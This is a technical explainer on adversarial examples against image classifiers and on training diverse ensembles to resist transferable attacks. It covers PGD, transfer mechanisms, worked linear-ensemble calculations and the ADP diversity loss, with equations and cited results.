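# Training diverse ensembles to resist transferable adversarial examples

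## Transferable attacks and the case for a diverse ensemble

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The classifier is usually a neural network that sorts images into fixed classes, and the change is typically too small for a person to notice. For example, the network might label a picture a truck even though it still looks like a cat. Many adversarial examples work on more than one network, so an attacker can build one against their own network and use it on a system whose insides they have never seen. One defense is to train several classifiers together so that they do not share weaknesses, and then combine their outputs. The group is called an ensemble, and each classifier is a member.

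### Attacks, budgets and combined outputs

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change a test allows. Most work on these ensembles applies this limit to each pixel separately, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small color images in ten classes, the usual budget is about 0.03, or 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file.

To see how an attacker spends that budget, start with what the network computes. It produces one raw score per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss

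$$L(x, y) = -\log p_y(x),$$

where $y$ is the true class of image $x$. The loss is near zero when the network is confident and right, and it grows without limit as the probability of the true class falls toward zero. An attacker does the reverse of training: the weights stay fixed, and the image changes so that the loss goes up.

The usual recipe is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as about the strongest attack available to someone who uses only gradients. It repeats one update:

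$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the direction that raises the loss. The attack moves every pixel a small step α in that direction, and the projection then clips any pixel that is more than ε from its original value. Attackers often start from a random point within the budget and run the attack several times, since different starts can lead to different adversarial examples. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε instead of repeating smaller steps.

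Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right under a stated attack and budget. A weak attack misses adversarial examples, so the score comes out too high. A well-known cause is gradient masking, where the gradients become useless to the attacker but the adversarial examples still exist. Even the softmax can cause gradient masking, because the probabilities of an almost certain network barely respond to small changes. *Strength in Numbers* (2018), a study of ensembles, therefore includes extra attacks that bypass the softmax and work on the logits.

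An ensemble also needs an aggregation rule, which turns its members' outputs into one prediction. Three are common.

- Averaged probabilities: each member applies its own softmax, and the ensemble returns the class with the highest mean probability. *Strength in Numbers* uses this rule.
- Averaged logits: the ensemble averages the raw scores and applies one softmax at the end. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) uses a weighted version to attack several models at once.
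- Majority vote: each member names a class, and the most frequent one wins. A vote is discrete, so it has no gradient for PGD to follow, as *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) points out; the attacker has to substitute something smooth, such as the summed logits.

The method of combining members' outputs can change the ensemble's prediction. For example, if there are two classes and three members give the true class probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.01, a majority vote picks the true class, and so does averaging the probabilities, which gives it 0.54. Averaging the logits gives the true class only about 0.35, so the ensemble picks the wrong one. This happens because logits are unbounded, so one very confident member can outweigh two moderately confident ones.

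### Why attacks transfer

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the weights of every ensemble member and the aggregation rule. An attacker without the weights can use a black-box transfer attack instead. They train a substitute network, called a surrogate, make adversarial examples on it, and try them on the real target. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) credits Szegedy and colleagues with first showing that adversarial examples transfer between models. It credits Papernot and colleagues with extending the finding beyond neural networks, both to transfer within other kinds of machine learning models and to transfer from one kind to another.

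Two networks that start from different random weights could easily have had different blind spots, so the transfer of attacks between them needs explaining. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) offered one geometric explanation. They studied how many separate directions around an image lead to a misclassification, and how many of those a second model shares. To count them, they looked for perpendicular perturbations that each raise the loss enough to fool the network. If the loss is roughly linear near the image, and a perturbation needs only a fraction α of the steepest possible rise in loss, there are at most $1/\alpha^2$ such directions (or as many as the image has dimensions, if that is fewer). For example, if a fifth of the steepest rise is enough, there can be up to 25.

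On two simple networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they found about 44 such directions per image on the source network, and about 25 of them also fooled the target. A random mixture of the directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89%. The attack was allowed a large perturbation, with a total length of 5, equivalent to changing each of the 784 pixels by about 0.18. With a pair of convolutional networks, which are more commonly used for images, the counts dropped to about 15 and 2. The number of shared directions evidently varies a lot between pairs of models, which is encouraging for efforts to reduce it.

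Tramèr and colleagues also measured decision boundaries, the surfaces where a model's prediction changes from one class to another. For most pairs of models and most directions, the distance from a test image to the boundary was larger than the gap between the two models' boundaries. An attacker who pushes an image slightly past the surrogate's boundary will therefore usually cross the target's boundary too.

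The other account concerns what networks learn from data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ from an image to a number. With two classes labeled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] > 0$. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation δ:

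$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \, y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] > 0.$$

Non-robust features are patterns that predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Ordinary training rewards any predictive pattern, so networks learn these along with features such as ears and tails. Because the patterns are in the data, two networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same ones, and a perturbation that flips a shared pattern fools both.

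"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment in which a network was trained on images whose labels all look wrong to a person. Each training image was assigned a wrong class by a fixed rule, perturbed slightly until an ordinary network put it in that class, and relabeled to match. A new network trained on these images still classified 43.7% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by chance. When the wrong classes were picked at random, the figure was 63.3%. The lower figure is better evidence that the network learned from the perturbations, because with random classes a little ordinary visual information can leak through and help, whereas under the fixed rule the visible content consistently points to the wrong answer.

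To test transfer, researchers trained five network designs on a mislabeled dataset they had made with a ResNet-50 (a common image network). The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five designs and one source network are limited evidence for a correlation, but its direction matches what the theory predicts.

Later work disputes how much the theory explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are fully useful, since a network should then be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are small parts of meaningful features, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than quirks of the dataset. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which are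 blind spots in one set of weights and do not directly use features of the data. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for something like these bugs, citing adversarial examples by Nakkiran that do not transfer and from which a network cannot learn to classify.

These disputes affect how hard it is to make an ensemble resist transferable attacks. A blind spot specific to one set of weights should be rare in other members even without special training. Shared non-robust features are harder to defend against, because the members have to learn different patterns from the same data. If those patterns are parts of the object itself, such as fragments of a cat's whiskers, there may be a limit to how much useful members can differ, since each still has to recognize cats.

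Transfer is not inevitable, though. In the 2017 study of transferable examples, researchers also trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s, and attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time. The researchers then gave two center pixels opposite signs in every 3 and equal signs in every 7. Only the quadratic model can use that clue. Both models were still easy to fool, but the perturbations that fooled one did not fool the other.

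### The argument for diversity

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, use a Venn diagram to make the case for a diverse ensemble. A rectangle represents all the perpendicular directions in which an attacker could push an image, and each circle inside it contains the directions that fool one member. Any direction inside the circle fools a single classifier, but an attack on a three-member ensemble needs a direction that lies in more than one circle. Ordinary training leaves the circles heavily overlapped, so the ensemble adds little protection. Training that moves the circles apart leaves few directions that fool enough members at once.

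*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives another reason to want a diverse ensemble, which is that no single member has to be robust. Each member can keep using non-robust features, which help it on clean (unperturbed) images, as long as the members use different ones. The hope is that the ensemble will resist attack and keep nearly all of its ordinary accuracy.

The argument has two premises, and both can fail. The first is that an attacker must fool several members to fool the ensemble. This is true when three members decide by majority vote, but not always when their probabilities are averaged. For example, with two classes, if the members give the true class probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.01, the mean is about 0.40, so the ensemble is wrong even though only one member was fooled.

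The other premise is that if the members share few weaknesses, few perturbations will succeed. Suppose a perturbation fools each of three members with probability $q$, independently. A majority vote then fails with probability $3q^2 - 2q^3$. At $q = 0.1$ this is 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single classifier. At $q = 0.5$ there is no improvement, and at $q = 0.9$ the vote fails 97% of the time, which is worse than any one member. Independence therefore helps against perturbations that are unlikely to fool any given member. But an attacker who can see the members can search for a perturbation that fools several of them at once, rather than drawing one at random. Such a perturbation can exist even when no member's own attack transfers. In the experiment with 3s and 7s, adding the two models' perturbations together fooled both.

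Kariyappa and Qureshi claim only a partial defense. Their attacker knows the training data and the network design but not the weights, and makes adversarial examples on a surrogate ensemble of five models. They chose an ensemble because its examples transferred better than those from a single surrogate. The likely reason, given in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, is that a perturbation that fools several models may lie in a direction that fools models in general.

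### Four attacks that go by the name of robustness

Papers on diverse ensembles report results against quite different attackers, and the word "robustness" can cover all of them.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Made on one member, tried on another | The weights of one member | Attacks transfer poorly between members. The combined output is still untested. |
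| Made on an ordinary surrogate ensemble | Similar training data and standard training | The ensemble resists attacks made on other, undefended models. |
| Made on a surrogate trained with the same defense | Similar training data and the defense's training method | The resistance survives when the method is public and only the weights are secret. |
| Made on the combined output | All weights and the aggregation rule | The ensemble resists an attacker who knows it fully, provided the attack was a strong one. |

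Yang and colleagues tested one ensemble design with eight members on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.03. It kept 65.0% accuracy against ordinary surrogates, 32.0% against surrogates trained with the same defense, and 10.7% against a white-box attack. The 65.0% figure therefore greatly overstates the accuracy to expect once the weights leak.

The strength of the white-box attack matters a great deal. Even an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defense under test, can make a fragile ensemble look robust if it is done poorly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got past all thirteen published defenses they examined, several of them ensembles, although nearly all had already been tested with some adaptive attack. One simple check is to compare white-box accuracy with transfer accuracy. An attacker who holds the weights can also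 use any example made on a surrogate, so accuracy under a proper white-box attack can't be higher than accuracy under transfer. If the published white-box accuracy is higher, the white-box attack missed adversarial examples that exist. Yang and colleagues found this in an earlier diverse ensemble and took it as a sign of gradient masking.

### Adversarial training as the standard of comparison

The method that any diverse ensemble has to measure up to is adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples made against itself. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two nested parts:

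$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner part uses PGD at every training step to search for the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the perturbed input. This training discourages the model from relying on patterns that a small perturbation can reverse, whereas a diverse ensemble keeps such patterns and spreads them among its members. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and 64% against transfer attacks.

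Earlier forms of adversarial training did less to block transferred attacks. In the 2017 measurements, the decision boundaries of an undefended model and an adversarially trained one were 0.63 apart, compared with 0.32 for two undefended models. This difference is far too small to stop a perturbation of length 5.

Adversarial training is slow. Yang and colleagues needed 11.5 hours to train a three-member ensemble this way, against one hour for ordinary training. It also lowers accuracy on clean images. Their adversarially trained ensemble of eight classified 79.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 94.4% for an ordinary ensemble. Under white-box attack with a perturbation budget of 0.03, however, it still classified 48.9% correctly, while the ordinary ensemble got none right. Diversity methods are meant to avoid the 15-point loss in clean accuracy, but they would have to match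 the 48.9% to replace adversarial training against an attacker with full knowledge.

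## Why members that do not share attacks can still fail together

In the experiment with 3s and 7s, attacks did not transfer between the linear and the quadratic model, but adding the two models' perturbations fooled both. The minimum size of such a joint perturbation is easy to calculate when all the members are linear. The linear calculations in this section are original worked examples, not published results, except where a paper is named.

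### Linear members and a limit on total length

This example uses two classes, labeled $y = \pm 1$, and an ensemble of K linear classifiers. Member i computes a score $f_i(x) = w_i \cdot x + b_i$ and picks the class that matches its sign. Its margin on an image is $y f_i(x)$, which is positive when the member is right and zero on its decision boundary. Every weight vector $w_i$, which is also the gradient of the score, has length 1. All members have the same margin m on the image, and every pair of gradients has the same cosine r. The ensemble averages the scores. For now, the budget limits the Euclidean (L2) length of the perturbation.

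The cheapest attack on one member moves the image straight against that member's gradient for a distance m. This takes the attacked member to its boundary and leaves every other member with a margin of $m(1 - r)$. With r = 0 the other members do not notice the attack at all. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove the general rule for linear models: an attack of length η on one model lowers another model's margin by η times the length of the other's weight vector times the cosine between the two. (A Rashomon set is the collection of models that fit a dataset almost equally well.)

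An attack on the ensemble follows the averaged gradient $\bar w = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i w_i$. Its squared length contains K squares, each equal to 1, and K(K−1) cross products, each equal to r:

$$\|\bar w\|^2 = \frac{K + K(K-1)r}{K^2} = \frac{1 + (K-1)r}{K}.$$

The ensemble's margin is also m, so the distance to its boundary is

$$\frac{m}{\|\bar w\|} = m\sqrt{\frac{K}{1+(K-1)r}}.$$

By symmetry, this perturbation lowers all the margins equally, so all K members reach their boundaries together. A smaller perturbation can beat a majority vote. With three members, the attacker needs to fool only two, and the same formula with K = 2 gives the distance, $m\sqrt{2/(1+r)}$. The table gives the results for three members.

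| Cosine r | Margin left on another member after an attack on one | Distance to the averaged ensemble's boundary | Distance at which two of three members reach theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00m | 1.00m |
| 0.5 | 0.5m | 1.22m | 1.15m |
| 0 | m | 1.73m | 1.41m |
| −0.4 | 1.4m | 3.87m | 1.83m |
| −0.5 | 1.5m | none | 2.00m |

In the row for r = 0, one perturbation of length 1.73m takes all three members to their boundaries, even though no attack transfers between them and the ensemble would get a perfect result on a test of transfer. The attacker has to move a distance m in each member's direction. Because the three directions are perpendicular, the total length by Pythagoras is $\sqrt{1+1+1}\,m = 1.73m$ rather than 3m.

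So orthogonal members help only a little against this attacker. The distance grows with the square root of K, so doubling it takes four members. If a single member can be fooled with a tenth of the budget, the defender needs 100 orthogonal members to move the ensemble's boundary to the edge of the budget. Any remaining alignment reduces the gain. For positive r, the distance can never grow by more than a factor of $1/\sqrt{r}$, however many members there are. That limit is 3.2 at r = 0.1 and 1.4 at r = 0.5.

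A published theorem has the same square root in it. Wu, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Learning Heterogeneity for Boosting Ensemble Robustness*, define an ensemble's vulnerability as the largest change in its members' average loss within the budget, averaged over images. For small L2 perturbations and N members they find it proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma}{N}\sqrt{N + 2\sum_{i<j} r_{ij}},$$

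where σ² is the variance of each member's loss gradient and $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between the gradients of members i and j. If every correlation equals r, this is $\sigma\sqrt{(1+(N-1)r)/N}$, which is σ divided by the distance factor above.

The theorem's stated assumptions are odd, though. It assumes the gradients are independent and identically distributed, but independence would make every correlation in the formula zero. It also assumes they have zero mean because a well-trained model has converged, but convergence concerns the gradient with respect to the weights, and the attacker uses the gradient with respect to the image. The formula needs only equal variances and zero means. Wu and colleagues reasonably read it as a case for more members and lower correlation, but going from one member to three uncorrelated ones cuts the vulnerability only by a factor of 1.73.

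### A limit on each pixel

Under the usual per-pixel limit, the gain can vanish. If each pixel may change by up to ε, the attacker changes every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the margin. The margin then falls by $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$, where the L1 norm $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A member with margin m reaches its boundary at $\varepsilon = m/\|w\|_1$.

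Now suppose that one member uses only the top third of the image, another the middle and the last the bottom, and that their gradients all have the same L1 norm, c. Because the members share no pixels, their gradients are orthogonal, and an attack confined to one member's pixels doesn't affect the others. Averaging divides each gradient by three, but the gradients don't overlap, so their L1 norms add and the average has L1 norm $\frac{1}{3}(c + c + c) = c$. The ensemble can therefore be fooled at $\varepsilon = m/c$, the same perturbation size as a single member. A per-pixel limit lets the attacker change all three regions by the full $\varepsilon$ at once, whereas an L2 limit would force the attacker to divide a fixed total perturbation length among them.

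Orthogonal gradients can also help a lot under the same limit. For example, two members that use the same two pixels might have gradients (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), which are also orthogonal and each have an L1 norm of 1. The second components have opposite signs, so they cancel when averaged. The average is (0.5, 0), with an L1 norm of 0.5, so the ensemble's boundary is twice as far away as a member's.

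The cosine is zero in both cases, yet one ensemble gains nothing and the other doubles its distance, so the cosine alone cannot show how much an ensemble has gained. The cosine is a Euclidean quantity, but under a per-pixel limit the gain depends on whether attacking the different members requires pushing the same pixels in opposite directions. Kariyappa and Qureshi train on cosines (through a penalty called the gradient alignment loss) but test with attacks that limit the largest pixel change. A low cosine might still accompany the kind of cancellation that helps, and the disjoint case is an extreme because real networks draw on overlapping pixels.

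### Gradients that cancel

To rule out a joint perturbation, training would have to push the members' gradients so far apart that no direction lowers every member's confidence in the true class at once. Adam and Speciel (2020) propose this condition in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*. They measure how far an ensemble is from meeting it by the share of all directions that lower every member's confidence, assuming that each member is roughly linear near the image. For one member the share is one half. For two members whose gradients form an angle θ it is $(\pi - \theta)/2\pi$, which is a quarter when the gradients are orthogonal. For K members with orthogonal gradients it is $1/2^K$, so with three such members one direction in eight lowers the confidence of all three.

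The share of directions that raise every member's loss does not measure how far an attacker must move along them. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to every gradient, so an attacker would have to move very far along it to fool the members. A gradient-based attacker instead takes the steepest direction that raises every loss. To stop that attacker, the share has to be zero or that steepest direction has to be shallow.

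If every pair of gradients has the same cosine $r$, the share reaches zero at $r = -1/(K-1)$. This is also the lowest value the cosine can take, since below it the squared length of the averaged gradient would be negative. With two members the limit is −1, the value Kariyappa and Qureshi describe as ideal for a pair of models. With three it is −0.5, where the gradients point 120 degrees apart, and with eight it is about −0.14. Adam and Speciel point out that training on pairwise cosines pushes the gradients toward this arrangement. They add that in a large ensemble the target is close to orthogonality, which they expect independently trained networks to have anyway. That expectation is hard to reconcile with how well attacks transfer between ordinary networks, at least if the linear picture is roughly right.

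At the limit, the members' gradients sum to zero. If the members are linear, their averaged score is then the same for every image, so the ensemble puts all images into one class. This makes it perfectly robust but unable to classify. A majority vote of the same members can still separate two classes, but if all members correctly classify the same image from one class, every image in the other class is misclassified by at least one member.

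The same problem arises just short of the limit. At r = −0.49, the formula for three members gives a distance of 12m. Suppose two images from opposite classes are a distance D apart. The ensemble's boundary has to pass between them, so it cannot be more than D/2 away from both. If the distance is 12m for both images, m can be at most about D/24, so the members can cancel this well only if each has a tiny margin. Because the factor of 12 is relative to the members' own margin, training can raise it by making the members worse.

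Neural networks are nonlinear, so their gradients can cancel at one image without canceling everywhere. This avoids the useless classifier, but the cancellation may not protect the ensemble. For example, suppose an ensemble has two members and a single input, and changing that input by δ gives the members margins of $1 + \delta - \delta^2$ and $1 - \delta - \delta^2$. At δ = 0 their gradients are 1 and −1, the ideal misalignment, and the averaged margin, $1 - \delta^2$, has a gradient of zero. A linear estimate would put the ensemble's boundary infinitely far away, but it is at δ = ±1, and each member on its own fails at a change of about 0.62.

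This is a simple case of gradient masking. The gradient is zero at the original image, so an attack that starts exactly there has no direction to follow. PGD with a random start escapes easily here because the gradient is nonzero whenever δ is nonzero, but a real network may stay nearly flat over a wider region. Accordingly, the bounds on transfer behind TRS, a later training method, depend on both how smooth the members are and how closely their gradients align.

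Adam and Speciel warn against reading too much into the measure. Their example is an ensemble with one member per class, each of which always returns its own class. One member is always right, so no perturbation makes every member wrong and the share of joint directions is zero, but the ensemble is useless. They also compare three ordinary networks, with an expected share of about 1/8, to three copies of one adversarially trained network, with a share of 1/2, and would not be surprised if the copies did better under attack.

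### What independence covers

The argument from independent failures does not mention gradients. Hsu and colleagues prove a general version of it for majority votes. They take an odd number k of models and a function that assigns each image a perturbation, which may be random. Each model misclassifies the perturbed image with probability at most p, with p below one half, and the failures are independent. The majority vote then fails with probability at most

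$$e^{-k\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\frac12 \| p)} = \big(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\big)^k,$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. The bound falls exponentially as models join the vote.

For three members that each fail with probability 0.2, the earlier formula, $3q^2 - 2q^3$, gives an exact ensemble failure rate of 0.104, about half that of one member. The theorem's bound is much looser. For three members it is 0.512, which is worse than the failure rate of a single model. The bound first drops below 0.2 with nine members, where it is 0.134 and the exact rate is 0.020.

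The theorem assumes that the members fail independently. This is plausible when the attacker chooses the perturbation without regard to how these particular members will respond, for example by making it on a surrogate that has little in common with them. The theorem formally allows any perturbation function, including one chosen using all the members' weights. But an attacker with the weights searches for perturbations that make the members fail together. This search makes the failures dependent, so the theorem no longer applies.

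Random Gaussian noise affects the margins of the three orthogonal linear members independently because their gradients are orthogonal. The assumption of independent failures therefore holds exactly, if we ignore the clipping of pixels to their valid range. In an image the size of those in CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 pixel values, the noise must have a total length of about 66m for each member to fail 20% of the time. The vote then fails 10.4% of the time, as calculated earlier. But a chosen perturbation slightly longer than 1.41m defeats the same vote on the same image every time, so independence under random noise implies almost nothing about the worst case.

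Even blind attacks may not produce independent failures, because some images are harder than others. Suppose that half of all images are easy and never fool a member, while on the other half each member fails independently with probability 0.4. Each member then fails on 20% of all images. A majority vote of three members fails on 35.2% of the hard images, or 17.6% of all images, so the vote loses most of its advantage over a single member.

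Hsu and colleagues allow for this in a second theorem, where the failures may have pairwise correlations of up to ρ. Writing $v = (1 + (k-1)\rho)\,p(1-p)$, the bound on the vote's failure rate becomes

$$\frac{v}{v + k(\frac12 - p)^2}.$$

For any positive ρ, this upper bound on the failure rate no longer goes to zero as k grows. At p = 0.2, it levels off at 15% for ρ = 0.1 and at 47% for ρ = 0.5. The real failure rate may be lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

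They also tried attacking several models at once, using small decision trees trained on samples of 100 data points. They added up to ten deliberately dissimilar trees one at a time and searched exhaustively for perturbations that would fool all the trees chosen so far. As the number of trees grew, the attack did less damage to each, apparently because few perturbations worked on all of them. This is evidence that a joint perturbation may not exist within a given size limit. But fooling every tree is harder than fooling a majority, and they scored the trees separately rather than as a vote. They also count the computation needed for the search as an obstacle for the attacker, but this does not carry over to neural networks, where the attacker can compute each member's gradient and add the gradients together.

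Hsu and colleagues' image experiment tested only transfer. They trained ten classifiers that shared a frozen network and differed in small adapters, then ran PGD against one at a time at a budget of 8/255. The attacked model's accuracy fell from 97% to 44%, while the other nine averaged 62%. The intended use is to switch to another model after an attack, which would recover about 18 points. But the nine unattacked models still lost about 36 points, so saying the attack "transfers poorly" understates the transfer. The paper explicitly does not claim that any one measure of diversity guarantees robustness to all adaptive attacks.

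A defender could also skip the combined output and answer each query with one member picked at random. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) shows that if the members' own failure rates under attack are ordered from smallest to largest, $\eta_1 \le \dots \le \eta_M$, the system's failure rate is at least the smallest of the values $\eta_k / k$. Three members that always fail under attack therefore leave at least a one-in-three chance of failure. Three orthogonal linear members, each with its decision boundary at distance m from the input, reach this minimum when the L2 budget is between m and 1.41m, because the attacker can fool any one member but not two at once. Above 1.41m the chance of failure is two in three, and above 1.73m the attack always succeeds.

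### Splitting the ensemble's adversarial loss

Low transfer and a low cosine are both incomplete accounts of diversity. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning*, derive a complete one by comparing the ensemble's loss under its own worst perturbation with the average of the members' losses, each under that member's worst perturbation.

Their main result uses squared loss, $(f(x) - y)^2$, and an ensemble $\bar f$ that averages the members' raw outputs. It also assumes that each member is linear within the budget: $f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x) \cdot \delta$. Write $e_j = |f_j(x) - y|$ for member j's error on the clean image and $g_j = \|\nabla f_j(x)\|_q$ for the size of its gradient. The norm q depends on how the budget measures perturbations: q = 2 for an L2 budget and q = 1 for a per-pixel one. The worst perturbation raises member j's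 error to $e_j + \varepsilon g_j$. With $\bar e$ and $\bar g$ for the error and gradient size of the ensemble itself, the decomposition is

$$
\begin{aligned}
(\bar e + \varepsilon \bar g)^2 = {} & \frac1K\sum_j (e_j + \varepsilon g_j)^2 \;-\; \frac1K\sum_j \big(f_j(x) - \bar f(x)\big)^2 \\
& -\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{K}\sum_j \big(g_j^2 - \bar g^2\big) \;-\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{K}\sum_j \big(g_j e_j - \bar g\,\bar e\big).
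\end{aligned}
$$

The left side is the ensemble's adversarial loss, and the right side starts with the members' average adversarial loss. The formula then subtracts three kinds of diversity:

- Prediction diversity is the spread of the members' outputs on the clean image. It does not depend on ε, so it matters most when the budget is small.
- Gradient diversity is the amount by which the members' squared gradient sizes exceed the ensemble's, on average. It grows with ε².
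- Cross diversity combines gradient sizes with errors and grows with ε.

Suppose three linear members have orthogonal unit gradients, and each has a clean error of 1 in the same direction. Under an L2 budget of ε = 1, each member's adversarial loss is $(1+1)^2 = 4$. The ensemble's gradient has length 0.577, so its adversarial loss is $(1.577)^2 = 2.49$. Gradient diversity accounts for 0.67 of the 1.51 difference and cross diversity for 0.84, while prediction diversity is zero because the outputs agree. If the members instead depend on disjoint pixels and the budget is per pixel, the L1 norm of the averaged gradient equals each member's. If their outputs also agree, all three kinds of diversity are zero and averaging does not reduce the adversarial loss.

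The sum of the subtracted terms is never negative, even without the linear approximation. Squared loss is convex, so under any one perturbation the ensemble's loss is at most the average of its members' losses. That average is at most the members' average loss when each faces its own worst perturbation. An averaged ensemble is therefore never worse than its average member by this measure. This guarantees little when the average member is easy to attack, so the first term deserves as much attention as the other three.

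Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, and Guo and colleagues give a version for two classes and averaged logits:

$$
\bar\ell_{\mathrm{adv}} = \frac1K\sum_j \ell_{j,\mathrm{adv}} \;-\; \frac{\varepsilon\,|y - \bar p|}{K}\sum_j (g_j - \bar g) \;-\; \frac1K\sum_j \mathrm{KL}(\bar p, p_j).
$$

The label y is now 0 or 1. The ensemble assigns probability $\bar p$ to class 1 on its own adversarial example, and member j assigns $p_j$ on its own. The middle term is gradient diversity and the last is cross diversity, but prediction diversity no longer appears as a separate term. The three-way split therefore comes partly from using the squared loss. Neither formula applies to ensembles that take a majority vote or average their members' probabilities.

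The linear approximation is hard to avoid. Guo and colleagues prove that exactly calculating the gap between the members' average adversarial loss and the ensemble's is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. This holds even for squared loss and two networks built from ReLUs, the most common simple activation function. Their proof also shows that diversity can work very well in principle. It uses two members that an attacker can fool only by moving one particular input in opposite directions, so both may be vulnerable, yet no perturbation makes their average worse than it is on the clean input.

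They also show with an example that the average cosine does not determine an ensemble's adversarial loss. They compare an ensemble of the functions $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - 3x_2$ with another pair that has the same cosine between its gradients, about −0.45. Under an L2 budget of 2, the members' average adversarial loss is 24 in both pairs, but the ensemble's adversarial loss is 8 for the first pair and about 7.2 for the second. The pairs differ in the sizes of their gradients and in their clean errors, which the cosine does not measure.

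A gap of 10% in a constructed example is modest. Guo and colleagues also ran an experiment on two classes from CIFAR-10, in which they increased the number of small convolutional networks in an ensemble from two to twelve. The ensemble's adversarial loss kept falling while the average cosine and the average member loss stayed nearly constant. This is weaker evidence against the cosine than it seems, because size alone also brings some improvement in the linear formula, where going from two members to twelve at a fixed r of 0.5 raises the distance from 1.15m to 1.36m. The experiment does show that the average cosine can't be used to compare ensembles of different sizes. For ensembles of the same size, the constructed pair is the better argument, and it leads Guo and colleagues to a training method that diversifies the members' predictions on adversarial examples instead of penalizing cosines.

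## Diversifying the members' wrong-class predictions

Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) training, which predates Guo and colleagues' method, diversifies the members' predictions on clean images. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) designed it to avoid a problem with the usual advice to make ensemble members' errors differ. That advice suits weak classifiers, but neural networks classify nearly every training image correctly, so their errors can only differ if some members become less accurate.

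ADP therefore leaves the true class alone and makes the members differ in how they spread the remaining probability over the wrong classes, which are the classes an attack could move the image into. If one member ranks "horse" second for a picture of a dog and another ranks "frog" second, a perturbation that makes the first member predict "horse" might not affect the other.

### From probabilities to a volume

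Take one training image with true class y, K members and C classes. Member k outputs a vector of probabilities $p^k$. ADP deletes the entry for y and rescales the C−1 wrong-class probabilities that remain so that the vector has Euclidean length 1. Call the result $u^k$, and let U be the matrix with $u^1, \dots, u^K$ as its columns. Pang and colleagues define the ensemble's diversity on this image as

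$$D = \det(U^\top U).$$

The entries of $U^\top U$ are the cosines between the members' wrong-class vectors, and its determinant is the squared volume of the parallelepiped whose edges are those vectors. The determinant equals 1 when the vectors are all perpendicular and 0 when two of them coincide. For two members with cosine $c$, it is $1 - c^2$.

Suppose two members are shown a picture of a dog, and each gives "dog" a probability of 0.7. The first gives 0.2 to "cat" and 0.1 to "horse", and the second gives 0.1 to "cat" and 0.2 to "horse". Their wrong-class vectors have a cosine of 0.8, so D is 0.36. If the second member had split its remaining probability between "frog" and "deer" instead, the cosine would be 0 and D would be 1. Because probabilities can't be negative, the vectors are perpendicular only when no two members give any probability to the same wrong class.

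The training loss for one image is

$$\sum_{k=1}^K -\log p^k_y \;-\; \alpha\, H(\bar p) \;-\; \beta \log D,$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the members' probabilities and $H(\bar p) = -\sum_i \bar p_i \log \bar p_i$ is its entropy, which is highest when every class has the same probability. The first term is the members' ordinary cross-entropy. The weights α and β control how strongly training rewards an uncertain average and diverse wrong-class predictions.

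All the members train together on the same batches of images, because the last two terms depend on every member's output. The extra computation is small, since the determinant involves only a K-by-K matrix. With five members, a pass through the CIFAR-10 training set took 227 seconds instead of 204.

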